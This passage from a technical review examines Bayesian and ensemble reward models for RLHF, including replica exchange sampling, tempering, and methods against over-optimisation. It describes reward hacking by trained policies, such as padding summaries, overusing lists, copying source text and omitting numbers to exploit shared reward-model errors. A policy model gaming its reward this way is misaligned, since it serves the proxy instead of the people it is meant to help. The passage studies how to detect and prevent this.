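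In *Fast Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) correct for batch noise by estimating it and injecting that much less noise. They also run the hot chains on rough gradients that take less compute, and the errors in these gradients supply the extra noise that a higher temperature requires. Their correction assumes that the errors are normally distributed, which may not hold for language models. In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) measured the errors while training low-rank adapters on the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B in batches of four. The errors looked heavy-tailed and grew with distance from the end point of training. If their variance is infinite, no finite amount of injected noise can compensate.

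Sahin and colleagues therefore take the median of three gradient estimates and add the deviation of a fourth, capped at a maximum size. On a set of science questions, averaging ten sampled adapters gave 92.1% accuracy, against 86.7% for plain Langevin sampling, 91.6% for an ensemble and 91.9% for the Laplace approximation. Averaging also gave the lowest log loss of the eleven methods tested. But the practical version takes its steps with AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales each weight's step, and adds noise afterwards. The accuracy figures therefore don't show that the draws follow the posterior at a known temperature. The convergence theory doesn't guarantee this either, because its measure of error can be small even when a sampler gives separate modes the wrong probabilities.

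### Swapping between chains

The time a chain takes to cross an energy barrier grows roughly as $e^{\Delta U/T}$, where $\Delta U$ is the barrier's height. For a barrier of 20 nats, this factor is 485 million at $T=1$ and 148 at $T=4$. A hot chain therefore moves between modes easily, but its draws come from the wrong distribution.

Replica exchange runs both chains and occasionally proposes that they swap parameters. Suppose the chain at $T_1$ has energy $U_1$ and the hotter chain at $T_2$ has energy $U_2$. The probability density of this pair is proportional to $e^{-U_1/T_1-U_2/T_2}$. Dividing the density after the swap by the density before it gives the acceptance rule:

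$$P(\text{swap})=\min\left\{1,\;\exp\left[\left(\frac1{T_1}-\frac1{T_2}\right)(U_1-U_2)\right]\right\}$$

If the hot chain's setting has lower energy than the cold chain's, the swap always happens. If its energy is 3 nats higher and the temperatures are 1 and 2, the swap happens 22% of the time. The developer keeps only the cold chain's draws, which now include modes that the chain could not have reached alone.

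This rule leaves the distribution at each temperature unchanged. Replica exchange is therefore a way to compute a tempered posterior, and adds no protection against over-optimisation beyond what that posterior offers. It also produces draws at every temperature on the ladder, so a developer could plot the average score of a padded response against $T$ and see a switch to a length rule that would not show up in a single stuck chain.

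Under likelihood tempering, the prior cancels from the rule and $U$ becomes the negative log-likelihood. *Closing the Evidence Gap* (2025), a paper on fast parallel tempering, uses this form. The hottest chain then approaches the prior, which is convenient because a developer can usually sample from the prior directly.

Intermediate temperatures matter most where the posterior shifts from one solution to another. In the earlier example with a crude length rule, the accurate solution fits the 50,000 comparisons better by a total of 100 nats, and the two solutions have equal posterior mass near $T=2$. If we ignore the spread within each solution, a direct swap between an accurate chain at $T=1$ and a length-rule chain at $T=2.2$ is accepted with probability $e^{-54.5}$. The same swap between $T=1.9$ and $T=2$ is accepted with probability 7%, so closely spaced chains around the transition can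 connect the two solutions.

### Noisy energies bias the swaps

The swap rule uses the energies of both chains, but a batch gives only estimates of them. Even if the estimates are right on average, their exponential is too large on average, because overestimates of the exponent raise the result by more than underestimates lower it.

Suppose the temperatures are 1 and 2 and the hot chain's energy is 10 nats higher, so the true swap probability is 0.7%. If each energy estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 5, the chains swap 14% of the time, and the cold chain receives poor parameter settings about 20 times too often.

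Deng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Non-convex Learning via Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, adapted a correction that physicists had developed for noisy energies. Write $a=1/T_1-1/T_2$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one energy estimate. The error in the difference $\tilde U_1-\tilde U_2$ has variance $2\sigma^2$, and averaging the exponential of a normal error multiplies it by $e^{a^2\sigma^2}$. Subtracting the same amount in advance gives

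$$\exp\left[a\left(\tilde U_1-\tilde U_2-a\sigma^2\right)\right]$$

which has the right average. As Li and colleagues point out, the swap probability still isn't quite right, because the rule caps it at 1. In the example it falls to 0.3%, about half its true value. With normal errors of known variance, however, the reverse swap becomes rarer in the same proportion, so the cold chain still samples the correct distribution. The price is fewer swaps.

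For neural networks at temperatures of 0.01 and 0.05, Deng and colleagues found corrections thousands of times larger than the energies, so the chains would never swap. They therefore divided the correction by a factor $F$, which allows more swaps but introduces some bias. In a simulation with two distant modes, the exact correction produced no swaps in 100,000 steps. $F=2$ matched the target best, although the chains swapped only 0.4% of the time. Larger values produced more swaps but a worse match. For image classifiers, the best starting value of $F$ was 300,000, which removes almost all of the correction.

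This problem is mostly avoidable for reward models because preference datasets are small. Computing the exact log-likelihood of 50,000 comparisons takes 195 forward passes on batches of 256, which is about as much computation as 65 training steps. With one swap attempt every 1,000 steps, using exact energies would add about 7% to the computation.

### Results on images and larger networks

Deng and colleagues tested two chains on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For a 20-layer network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 72.5% with one chain to 74.1% with two. For the largest network, it rose from 83.8% to 84.4%. Gains on CIFAR-10 were between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points. The first five swaps brought most of the benefit.

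In a follow-up, *Accelerating Convergence of Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient MCMC via Variance Reduction*, Deng, Karagiannis and colleagues (2020) reduced the noise in the energies. They periodically computed the exact energy at a saved copy of the parameters, then used batches only to estimate the change since then. The number of swaps rose from about five to about a hundred. The table shows their results for the 20-layer network.

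| Method | Chains × passes through the data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 × 500 | 94.07% | 71.93% |
| Single chain | 1 × 500 | 94.16% | 72.09% |
| Replica exchange | 2 × 500 | 94.56% | 73.94% |
| Replica exchange, less noisy energies | 2 × 500 | 94.84% | 74.83% |
| Single chain, cyclical step size | 1 × 1,000 | 94.61% | 74.21% |

The last method repeatedly raises and lowers the step size so that one chain visits several modes. With the same total number of passes, it did slightly better than plain replica exchange on all three networks and both datasets, so much of the original gain may have come from extra computation rather than from swapping. Replica exchange can still finish sooner, because its two chains can run in parallel.

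These results also provide little evidence about posterior weights. In the main experiments, the cold chain started at $T=0.01$ and cooled from there, and the swaps used heavily weakened corrections. The experiments show that swapping helps a network find good solutions, but a developer who wants a posterior at $T=1$ also needs to sample those solutions in the right proportions.

Researchers have since applied sampling to larger networks, mostly without a temperature ladder. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which argues that sampling is ready for wider use in deep learning, collects examples that sample at least 11 million parameters. The largest samples 218 million of the 8 billion parameters in the language model Llama 3. The sampled model's uncertainty separated unfamiliar text from familiar text much better than an ordinarily trained network's did, scoring 0.95 against 0.80, where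 0.5 is chance, but its loss on English text was slightly worse.

None of their examples uses replica exchange, which they list among the methods that still lack practical guidance. Recent papers that apply it to network weights include *Morephy-Net* (2025) and *Architecture-Aware Mixed Precision for Replica-Exchange Training of Geometry-Aware Neural Operators* (2026). Both train networks for scientific computing rather than on preference data.

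### How many chains a large network needs

Even with exact energies, two chains can swap only if their energies overlap. In a Gaussian basin with $d$ parameters, the average energy above the minimum is $dT/2$. With ten million parameters it is 5,000,000 nats at $T=1$ and 5,050,000 at $T=1.01$. The average exponent in the swap rule is then

$$\left(1-\frac1{1.01}\right)\times(-50{,}000)\approx-495$$

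The exponent varies from one attempt to the next with a standard deviation of only about 31, so the chains would never swap.

For a small relative gap $\epsilon$ between neighbouring temperatures, the average exponent is about $-d\epsilon^2/2$. About 48% of swaps succeed when this average is $-1$, which requires $\epsilon=\sqrt{2/d}$, or 0.00045. Reaching $T=2$ with gaps of this size takes $\log 2/0.00045$, or about 1,550 temperatures, each with its own chain. With a success rate of 23%, about 900 would be enough.

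A useful parameter setting must also travel down the whole ladder. Deng (2021) explains in *Non-convex Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that with $P$ rungs and ordinary swapping, this takes time proportional to $P^2$, because each setting moves up and down at random. For 1,550 rungs, $P^2$ is 2.4 million. Schemes that alternate between even and odd pairs of neighbours can keep a setting moving in one direction, which in the ideal case reduces a round trip to about $2P$ rounds. In *Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports*, Zhang, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025) train neural networks to transform the settings before each swap, so that neighbouring chains need less overlap.

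A singular network may need far fewer rungs. Near a solution with learning coefficient $\lambda$, the average excess energy is $\lambda T$, so $\lambda$ replaces $d/2$. The ladder to $T=2$ then needs about $0.69\sqrt\lambda$ rungs. If $\lambda$ were a hundredth of $d/2$, the number of rungs would fall by a factor of ten. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) cites work that uses the learning coefficient in this way to choose the best swap probabilities.

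| Sampled weights | Rungs if $\lambda=d/2$ | Rungs if $\lambda$ is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 (one rank-8 adapter) | 44 | 4 |
| 1 million | 490 | 49 |
| 10 million | 1,550 | 155 |
| 218 million | 7,200 | 720 |

The saving depends on tempering only the likelihood. Under full tempering, the prior's energy also enters the swap rule, and a normal prior contributes $T/2$ for every direction the data do not constrain. The total energy then stays close to $dT/2$ however flat the likelihood is.

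The same calculation casts doubt on the swaps in the image experiments. The 20-layer network has about 270,000 weights, and its two temperatures differed by a factor of five. Even if $\lambda$ were only 1,000, the average exponent between two chains in equilibrium would be −3,200, so the swaps must have come from noisy energy estimates or from chains that had not reached equilibrium.

For a reward model, the realistic choice is to freeze the language model and sample a small number of weights on top of it, so that all the chains can share one copy of the frozen weights. A linear head with 512 weights needs only 11 temperatures, but its posterior has a single mode, so there are no other modes for replica exchange to reach. The smallest useful targets are a head with a hidden layer or a low-rank adapter. Sommer and Rügamer also see adapters as the practical route for large models, although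 adapters covering every layer can easily exceed a million weights in total.

### Which modes are worth finding

Replica exchange is useful when the posterior contains distinct reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well. Suppose one mode rewards facts and holds 80% of the probability, while another rewards length and holds 20%. If the first scores a padded response 0 and the second scores it 3, the posterior-mean reward is 0.6. A chain that never leaves the first mode would give an estimate of 0, and its samples would not show that the two modes score the response differently.

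An ensemble of independently trained reward models can also find both modes, with much less compute. But the share of members in each mode depends on their initialisation and training, not on posterior probability. If 60% of the members learn the length rule, the ensemble's average score for the padded response is 1.8. The ensemble mean then ranks the padded response above a concise one that both modes score at 1, whereas the posterior mean ranks the concise response higher.

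Sommer and Rügamer say that ensembles lack principled weights and don't capture the uncertainty within a mode. They suggest starting a chain from each trained member. In one small regression task, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain started this way. Separate chains capture the spread within each mode, but if they never cross between modes, the weights still come from the ensemble. Replica exchange also corrects those weights.

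The relative weights of the modes matter if the developer trains the policy on the average score across draws. If the developer uses the minimum score instead, one reward model from each mode is enough, so an ensemble works as well as replica exchange.

Weighting the modes correctly can remove useful disagreement. Over 50,000 comparisons, a difference of 0.0001 in average loss adds up to 5 nats. If two modes have equal volume and differ by this much, the one that fits slightly worse holds 0.7% of the posterior at $T=1$, and 27% at $T=5$ under likelihood tempering. An ensemble might keep that mode in half its members. If the likelihood overstates the evidence from each comparison, the ensemble's cruder weights could be safer.

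Much of the variety a sampler finds is useless for a reward model, because it consists of equivalent copies of the same network, which give every response the same score. Moving between these copies looks like progress if a developer tracks the parameters, so it is better to track scores on a fixed set of responses, including some from the policy.

Better sampling also can't find reward models that the posterior doesn't contain. If every mode that fits the comparisons rewards length, running more chains would make the estimate of the posterior more precise, but the sampled reward models would still wrongly reward length.

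### Tempering a generator's inputs

Several recent papers combine parallel tempering with rewards in a different way, by sampling the outputs of a generative model while holding the reward function fixed. Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, introduced PATHS, a method for image generators that turn random noise into a picture. Its chains search over the starting noise $x$, with the target

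$$p(x)\,\exp\left\{\frac{r(x)}{\alpha T}\right\}$$

where $p$ is the usual noise distribution, $r(x)$ is the reward of the picture predicted from $x$, and $\alpha$ plays the part of the KL coefficient $\beta$. Raising $T$ in PATHS is therefore the same as raising $\beta$. It has no effect on which reward functions count as plausible.

One of the test tasks for PATHS is to generate a picture with several objects in specified positions. A cold chain may get stuck on noise that puts two of four objects in the right place, because every small change makes the picture worse. PATHS adds hotter chains, for example at temperatures of 2, 4 and 8, and proposes swaps between chains every five steps. It beat earlier methods that used the same number of reward evaluations, most clearly on complicated requests. This small number of chains is probably enough because only the reward enters the swap rule,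 and the reward varies far less than the energy of millions of weights.

*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) applies parallel tempering to language model outputs, and *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) derives swap rules for text weighted by a fixed reward. Both methods bring the output closer to the exact optimum for a given reward and KL coefficient. If the reward is a learned model and some of its highest scores are errors, a sampler that more reliably reaches rare, high-scoring outputs will also more reliably reach those errors.

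## Whether sampled reward models disagree where the policy goes

A penalty on disagreement protects a policy only if the sampled reward models disagree about the responses they overrate. Write each model's score for a response as the gold reward plus two errors: $b$, which all the models share, and $e_i$, which differs from model to model and has mean 0 and variance $v$. The average score of $M$ models then has an expected squared error of

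$$b^2+\frac{v}{M}$$

but their disagreement estimates only $v$. Optimisation selects responses with a large $b$ just as readily as responses with a large $e_i$.

Most evidence on how these two errors compare comes from ensembles of reward models trained with different random seeds. The two best-known studies are from 2023 and used models that are small and old by current standards.

### Ensembles that share a pretrained model

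Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same 46,000 prompts, each with a pair of responses labelled by the gold model. The five started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random initialisation of the output layer and the order of the data. Human annotators often disagree, so the team also ran every experiment with 25% of the labels flipped.

In best-of-N with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles ended with about 30% more gold reward than a single reward model when the labels had no noise, and up to about 75% more when they did. Combining the ensemble's rewards by taking their minimum or penalising their variance led to no over-optimisation in either case, but taking their mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

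PPO was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop it, which lowered gold reward a lot.

The team also tracked the variance of the five scores during PPO, which tests the premise more directly. When the policy optimised the mean, the variance almost tripled without label noise and grew about 2.5 times with it. Optimisation therefore moved the policy towards responses on which the models disagreed. With a variance penalty of $c=0.1$ and noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20%.

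That last figure also suggests that the method has limits. If gold reward still falls in a run where disagreement barely grows, the five models probably share the remaining error.

Under full tempering of a Gaussian posterior, only the product $cT$ matters, so varying $c$ is the closest these experiments come to varying the temperature. Most reasonable values of $c$ gave similar final gold rewards. Adding a fourth model helped noticeably, but a fifth added little.

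The spread of a seed ensemble depends on the training procedure, so it can differ greatly from posterior uncertainty. Five linear heads on one frozen network, trained with a penalty on the size of the weights, would all have reached the same optimum and agreed perfectly, however few comparisons there were. The five proxies in these experiments were also trained on the same flipped labels, so any error those labels cause in all five doesn't show up as disagreement.

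### Different pretraining, same hacks

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether reward models disagree more if they don't share a pretrained network. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed within each size. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, which both used human preference data, and writing news summaries that stay faithful to the source.

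On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to overrate the same responses. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's responses became less similar, most of all at low $\beta$ and between models with different pretraining.

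The pretraining seed matters because reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network share its error, which averaging them doesn't reduce. Suppose pretraining contributes an error with variance $p$ and fine-tuning one with variance $f$, in addition to the error $b$ that all the models share. The average of five reward models then has error variance $p+f/5$ if they come from one pretrained network and $(p+f)/5$ if each was pretrained separately. If $p=f=1$, these are 1.2 and 0.4, compared with 2 for a single model. Disagreement among models from one pretrained network also understates their uncertainty, because it reflects only $f$.

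The measured gains were smaller but in the same order. For Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-N with the largest reward models, the selected summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five fine-tuning seeds and 90% with five pretraining seeds. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data. In reinforcement learning with a single reward model, the judge's score often fell while the proxy reward rose. With separately pretrained ensembles, the score fell only at the smallest model size. A prompted PaLM 2 judge that had not seen the preference data detected more reward hacking, so some of the apparent robustness came from errors that the T5 judge shared with the proxies.

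Penalising disagreement added little in these experiments. The plain mean was usually the best method or close to it, although the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation did slightly better for the smaller models on Reddit summaries. This differs from what Coste and colleagues found with noisy labels, but the best-of-N tests here stopped at 64 responses, or about 3.2 nats, while theirs reached 8.4 nats.

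Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies' writing that the ensembles had failed to prevent:

- **Lists.** About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data contained a list, whether annotators had preferred them or not. After training, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- **Length and copying.** Reddit summaries became twice as long, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post also doubled. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied only slightly more.
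- **Missing detail.** News summaries trained for faithfulness became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

Length is the clearest case of a shared error, because the policies trained on each member separately also wrote longer summaries. The lists are less clearly a shared error, because two of the five members encouraged them less. The analysis of these hacks used only the ensemble mean, so it doesn't rule out that a pessimistic reward, which penalises such disagreement, would have reduced the lists.

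The paper's explanation is that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from that boundary, into regions where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Averaging converges to the shared error

Monteiro Paes and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Let $r_1,\dots,r_M$ be bounded reward models drawn independently from one distribution, for example by repeating the training run, and let $\bar r$ be the mean of that distribution. As $M$ grows, the gold reward of a policy trained on the average of the $M$ models approaches that of a policy trained on $\bar r$. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt M$, so halving it takes at most four times as many models.

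The gap between the average of the $M$ scores and $\bar r$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt M$. The bound for bounded rewards described earlier converts this gap into a limit on the difference in gold reward, but its constant can grow exponentially as $\beta$ falls. A developer who optimises strongly may therefore need far more models for the guarantee to be useful.

If $\bar r$ equals the gold reward, a large ensemble is as good as the gold reward. If all the models share an error, the ensemble converges to a policy that exploits that error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite the hacks above as an example of the second case, though they ran no ensembling experiment.

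The solvable model with two features shows both effects. Its posterior overrates a confident tone, and a policy trained on one draw at $T=1$ gets an average gold reward of 1.00, with a standard deviation of 1.02. Averaging 5 draws lowers the standard deviation to 0.46, and averaging 100 lowers it to 0.10. But the average gold reward stays at 1.00, while a policy trained on the true reward at the same $\beta$ would get 2.50.

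In a Gaussian posterior, averaging also has the same effect as lowering the temperature. The mean of $M$ draws at temperature $T$ has the same distribution as a single draw at temperature $T/M$, so a developer who raises $T$ to 4 and then averages four draws gets the equivalent of a single draw at $T=1$. The developer keeps the extra width only by using the disagreement between the draws as well as their average.

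### Why raising the temperature doesn't expose a shared error

Full tempering widens a Gaussian posterior by the same factor in every direction, so it doesn't change which features the sampled reward models disagree about most. A shared error is large compared with the models' disagreement about it, and it remains so at every temperature.

Suppose a reward model for summaries gives copying and factual accuracy a weight of 1 each. The posterior standard deviation is 0.1 for copying and 0.3 for accuracy, because annotators could see copying in every comparison but could check the facts in only some. People want accuracy, but they preferred copied text only because it was fluent. The table gives the share of sampled reward models that would penalise each feature.

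| $T$ | Penalise copying | Penalise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% |
| 25 | 2% | 25% |
| 100 | 16% | 37% |

By the time a noticeable minority of the samples penalise copying, many more penalise accuracy, so a pessimistic policy would give up accuracy first. Likelihood tempering doesn't avoid this. With a standard normal prior on each weight, 4% of the draws at $T=25$ penalise copying and 35% penalise accuracy.

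Warming the posterior can expose the flaw if it shifts probability to a separate mode that fits the annotators' choices almost as well without rewarding copying. If copied text won consistently, there may be no such mode.

A developer can test the premise by collecting trusted scores for some of the policy's responses. Under a correct posterior, the squared gap between the posterior mean and the gold reward should on average equal the posterior variance. If the average squared gap is larger, the posterior is too narrow, and the developer can use the ratio of the two as a guide to setting $T$.

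That value can still be misleading. Suppose half of the policy's responses exploit a shared flaw and have an error of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the other half have an error of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ratio is then about 14. At $T=14$ the posterior looks right on average, but the flawed responses' scores are still 2.7 standard deviations from the truth, and the good responses' standard deviation is nine times their error. A pessimistic reward would therefore penalise the good responses more than the flawed ones. It is better to compare disagreement with error for each response, or to use the new scores to retrain the reward model.

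### Disagreement where the data are silent

Sampling can also fail in the opposite way, by adding disagreement where the single best fit was fine. If a feature never varies in the comparisons, a MAP estimate with a prior centred on zero gives it no weight, while each posterior draw gives it a random weight from the prior.

This does no harm until the feature starts to vary. Suppose a reward model has learned the true reward, which has a standard deviation of 1 across the policy's responses. The model also has 100 other features that don't affect the true reward. They were constant in the training data, but in the policy's responses they have independent standard normal values. Their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1. In any one draw of the weights, these features together add to the scores noise with a standard deviation of about 1.

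| Reward used to choose the best of 100 responses | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 2.51 |
| One draw, $T=1$ | 1.77 |
| One draw, full tempering at $T=4$ | 1.12 |
| Average of ten draws, $T=1$ | 2.39 |

Likelihood tempering would leave the noise at its $T=1$ level. A variance penalty doesn't help the developer choose among these responses either, because the extra variance is nearly the same for all of them. The penalty does lower the score of a response that is unusual in one of these features, such as a good answer in a format that annotators never saw, even though the MAP estimate scores it correctly.

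Averaging enough draws removes the noise in a linear model, but the later layers of a network transform the noise non-linearly, so it can also shift the average prediction. This may partly explain why the HMC samples of Izmailov and colleagues, described earlier, were the most accurate on clean images but the least accurate on corrupted ones. Training images leave many combinations of weights almost undetermined, and corruption can activate them. This explanation would also fit their finding that a lower temperature helped on the corrupted images, because full tempering below $T=1$ shrinks the random weights.

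Posterior spread measures how uncertain a response's reward remains, given the comparisons and the assumed model. It matches the size of the reward error only when that error comes from a lack of data.

### How well current methods estimate uncertainty

*RewardUQ* compares four common ways to give a reward model error bars:

- an ensemble of small neural networks on top of one frozen language model;
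- an ensemble of low-rank adapters;
- an implicit reward from direct preference optimisation, with dropout, which switches off random units before the last layer to produce varied scores;
- a Bayesian linear head with a Laplace approximation.

The researchers trained these on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, starting from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the trained models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for evaluating reward models. Their main score rises with a method's confidence in the pairs it ranks correctly and falls with its confidence in the pairs it ranks wrongly.

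Of the four, the Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. All four had similar calibration. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

The starting network mattered more than the method. The team used both general-purpose Qwen3 models and versions that another group had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. With the general-purpose models, the two methods that keep the language model frozen did worse than the adapters and the dropout method, which can adjust the network's internal features. The two frozen methods improved substantially when they started from the reward models.

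This advice conflicts somewhat with the lesson from the T5 experiments. A better starting network should reduce the average error, but if every sampled model starts from it, they all inherit its remaining mistakes. A developer may therefore gain accuracy but lose the disagreement that a pessimistic reward relies on. *RewardUQ* cannot show which effect is larger, because it did not optimise any policy. The researchers left this step out so that the details of reinforcement learning would not obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

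*RewardUQ* also defines confidence more strictly than policy training requires. It counts a method as confident about a pair of responses only if their error bars don't overlap. But the error bars can overlap even when every sampled model ranks the two responses in the same order, for example if one model scores both high and another scores both low. The uncertainty of the difference in scores is more relevant to training a policy.

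### Recent methods under strong optimisation

Two papers from 2026 do measure gold reward, with quite different kinds of uncertainty.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) write the reward as a sum over about a thousand factors. Each response activates some of the factors, and weights shared by all responses determine how much each factor counts. Activations and weights can't be negative, and the prior favours most of them being near zero. The method learns an approximate posterior over both.

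For the best-of-N test, the team trained reward models based on two Gemma language models, each with about 2 billion parameters, on 40,000 comparisons. They selected from up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5 nats. With the newer Gemma model, the gold reward of an ordinary reward model's choices fell as $N$ grew, while the Bayesian model's choices remained consistent with the gold reward. The gold model learned from the same collection of preference data as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors, as the T5 judge did.

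The prior, which disfavours using many weak cues at once, is a more likely cause of the improvement than disagreement between samples, which probably didn't help because Duan and colleagues describe no penalty on it. On a set of comparisons in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 with the ordinary model to 0.12 with this method. If the prior is the cause, the method reduces the shared error directly, by making reward functions that reward length less plausible.

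The paper also includes a sweep over $\eta$, the weight on the KL term in its training objective. The objective is the average log-likelihood per comparison minus $\eta$ times the KL divergence between the approximate posterior and the prior. For the shared weights, this is roughly likelihood tempering at $T=n\eta$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The best value, $\eta=10^{-5}$, corresponds to a cold posterior with $T=0.4$, and the smallest, $\eta=10^{-6}$, to $T=0.04$. The team reports only accuracy on held-out comparisons for this sweep, where the differences were moderate, and not the gold reward of an optimised policy.

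The evidence from full reinforcement learning is weaker. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of responses and on average preferred the trained policy in 51% of cases and its starting model in 31%, with 18% ties. This shows that training helped, but testing the Bayesian part would require comparing the trained policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model.

Some of the paper's benchmark averages are also wrong. For one of the two policies, the reported average accuracy rises from 55.7% before training to 62.3% after. But the eight individual scores before training average 62.1%, so the gain is about 0.2 percentage points, and the best competing method reaches 63.9%. For the other policy, the gain is 7.5 points rather than the reported 12.2, and about two thirds of it comes from a single trivia benchmark.

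Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use neither a posterior nor an ensemble. They start from the sign of a response's advantage, which decides whether training makes the response more or less likely, and calculate how far the weights of the linear head would have to move before the sign changes:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

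Here $A_j$ is the score of response $j$ minus the average for its group, $h_j$ is its embedding and $\bar h$ is the group's average embedding. The method multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets how large an error in the weights to allow for. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 2, but one lies 1 unit from the average embedding and the other 4 units, so their values of $\Delta_j$ are 2 and 0.5. With $\epsilon=0.4$, the first keeps 80% of its advantage and the second keeps 20%. If $\epsilon$ exceeds $\Delta_j$, the factor is negative and the update reverses direction.

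Ono and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries and general instructions, using Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. In most settings, it had the highest win rate according to a gold model, ahead of plain GRPO, a variance-penalised ensemble and two other methods for preventing reward hacking.

The method is closely related to tempering. If the head weights had a Gaussian posterior with the same standard deviation $s$ in every direction, a draw at temperature $T$ would reverse the sign with a probability that depends only on $\Delta_j/(s\sqrt T)$, so raising $T$ would be like raising $\epsilon$. But the method sets $\epsilon$ to a fixed quantile of $\Delta$ in each batch, so the overall amount of uncertainty has no effect and only the order of the responses by $\Delta$ matters. The method also ignores which directions the comparisons tested. It did better than an ensemble penalty in most settings,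 which suggests that ensemble disagreement is not an especially good guide to which responses the proxy gets wrong.

A large error shared by the sampled reward models would still pass this test. If padding raises the score a lot but changes the embedding only a little, $\Delta_j$ is large and the update is barely reduced.

Good uncertainty estimates on ordinary data don't guarantee protection against over-optimisation either. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict an interval for each response's rating. It adjusts the intervals on held-out data so that a chosen share, such as 90%, contain the actual rating, and proposes giving responses with wide intervals less weight in GRPO. On three datasets, the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals had smaller prediction errors than the most certain half under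 any other method tested.

According to the abstract, the method reduces reward hacking, but the reported experiments measure only prediction on fixed datasets. The limitations section leaves reinforcement learning to future work. The coverage guarantee assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out data. Optimising the policy breaks this assumption, and the policy can then find responses with high scores and narrow intervals but low gold reward.
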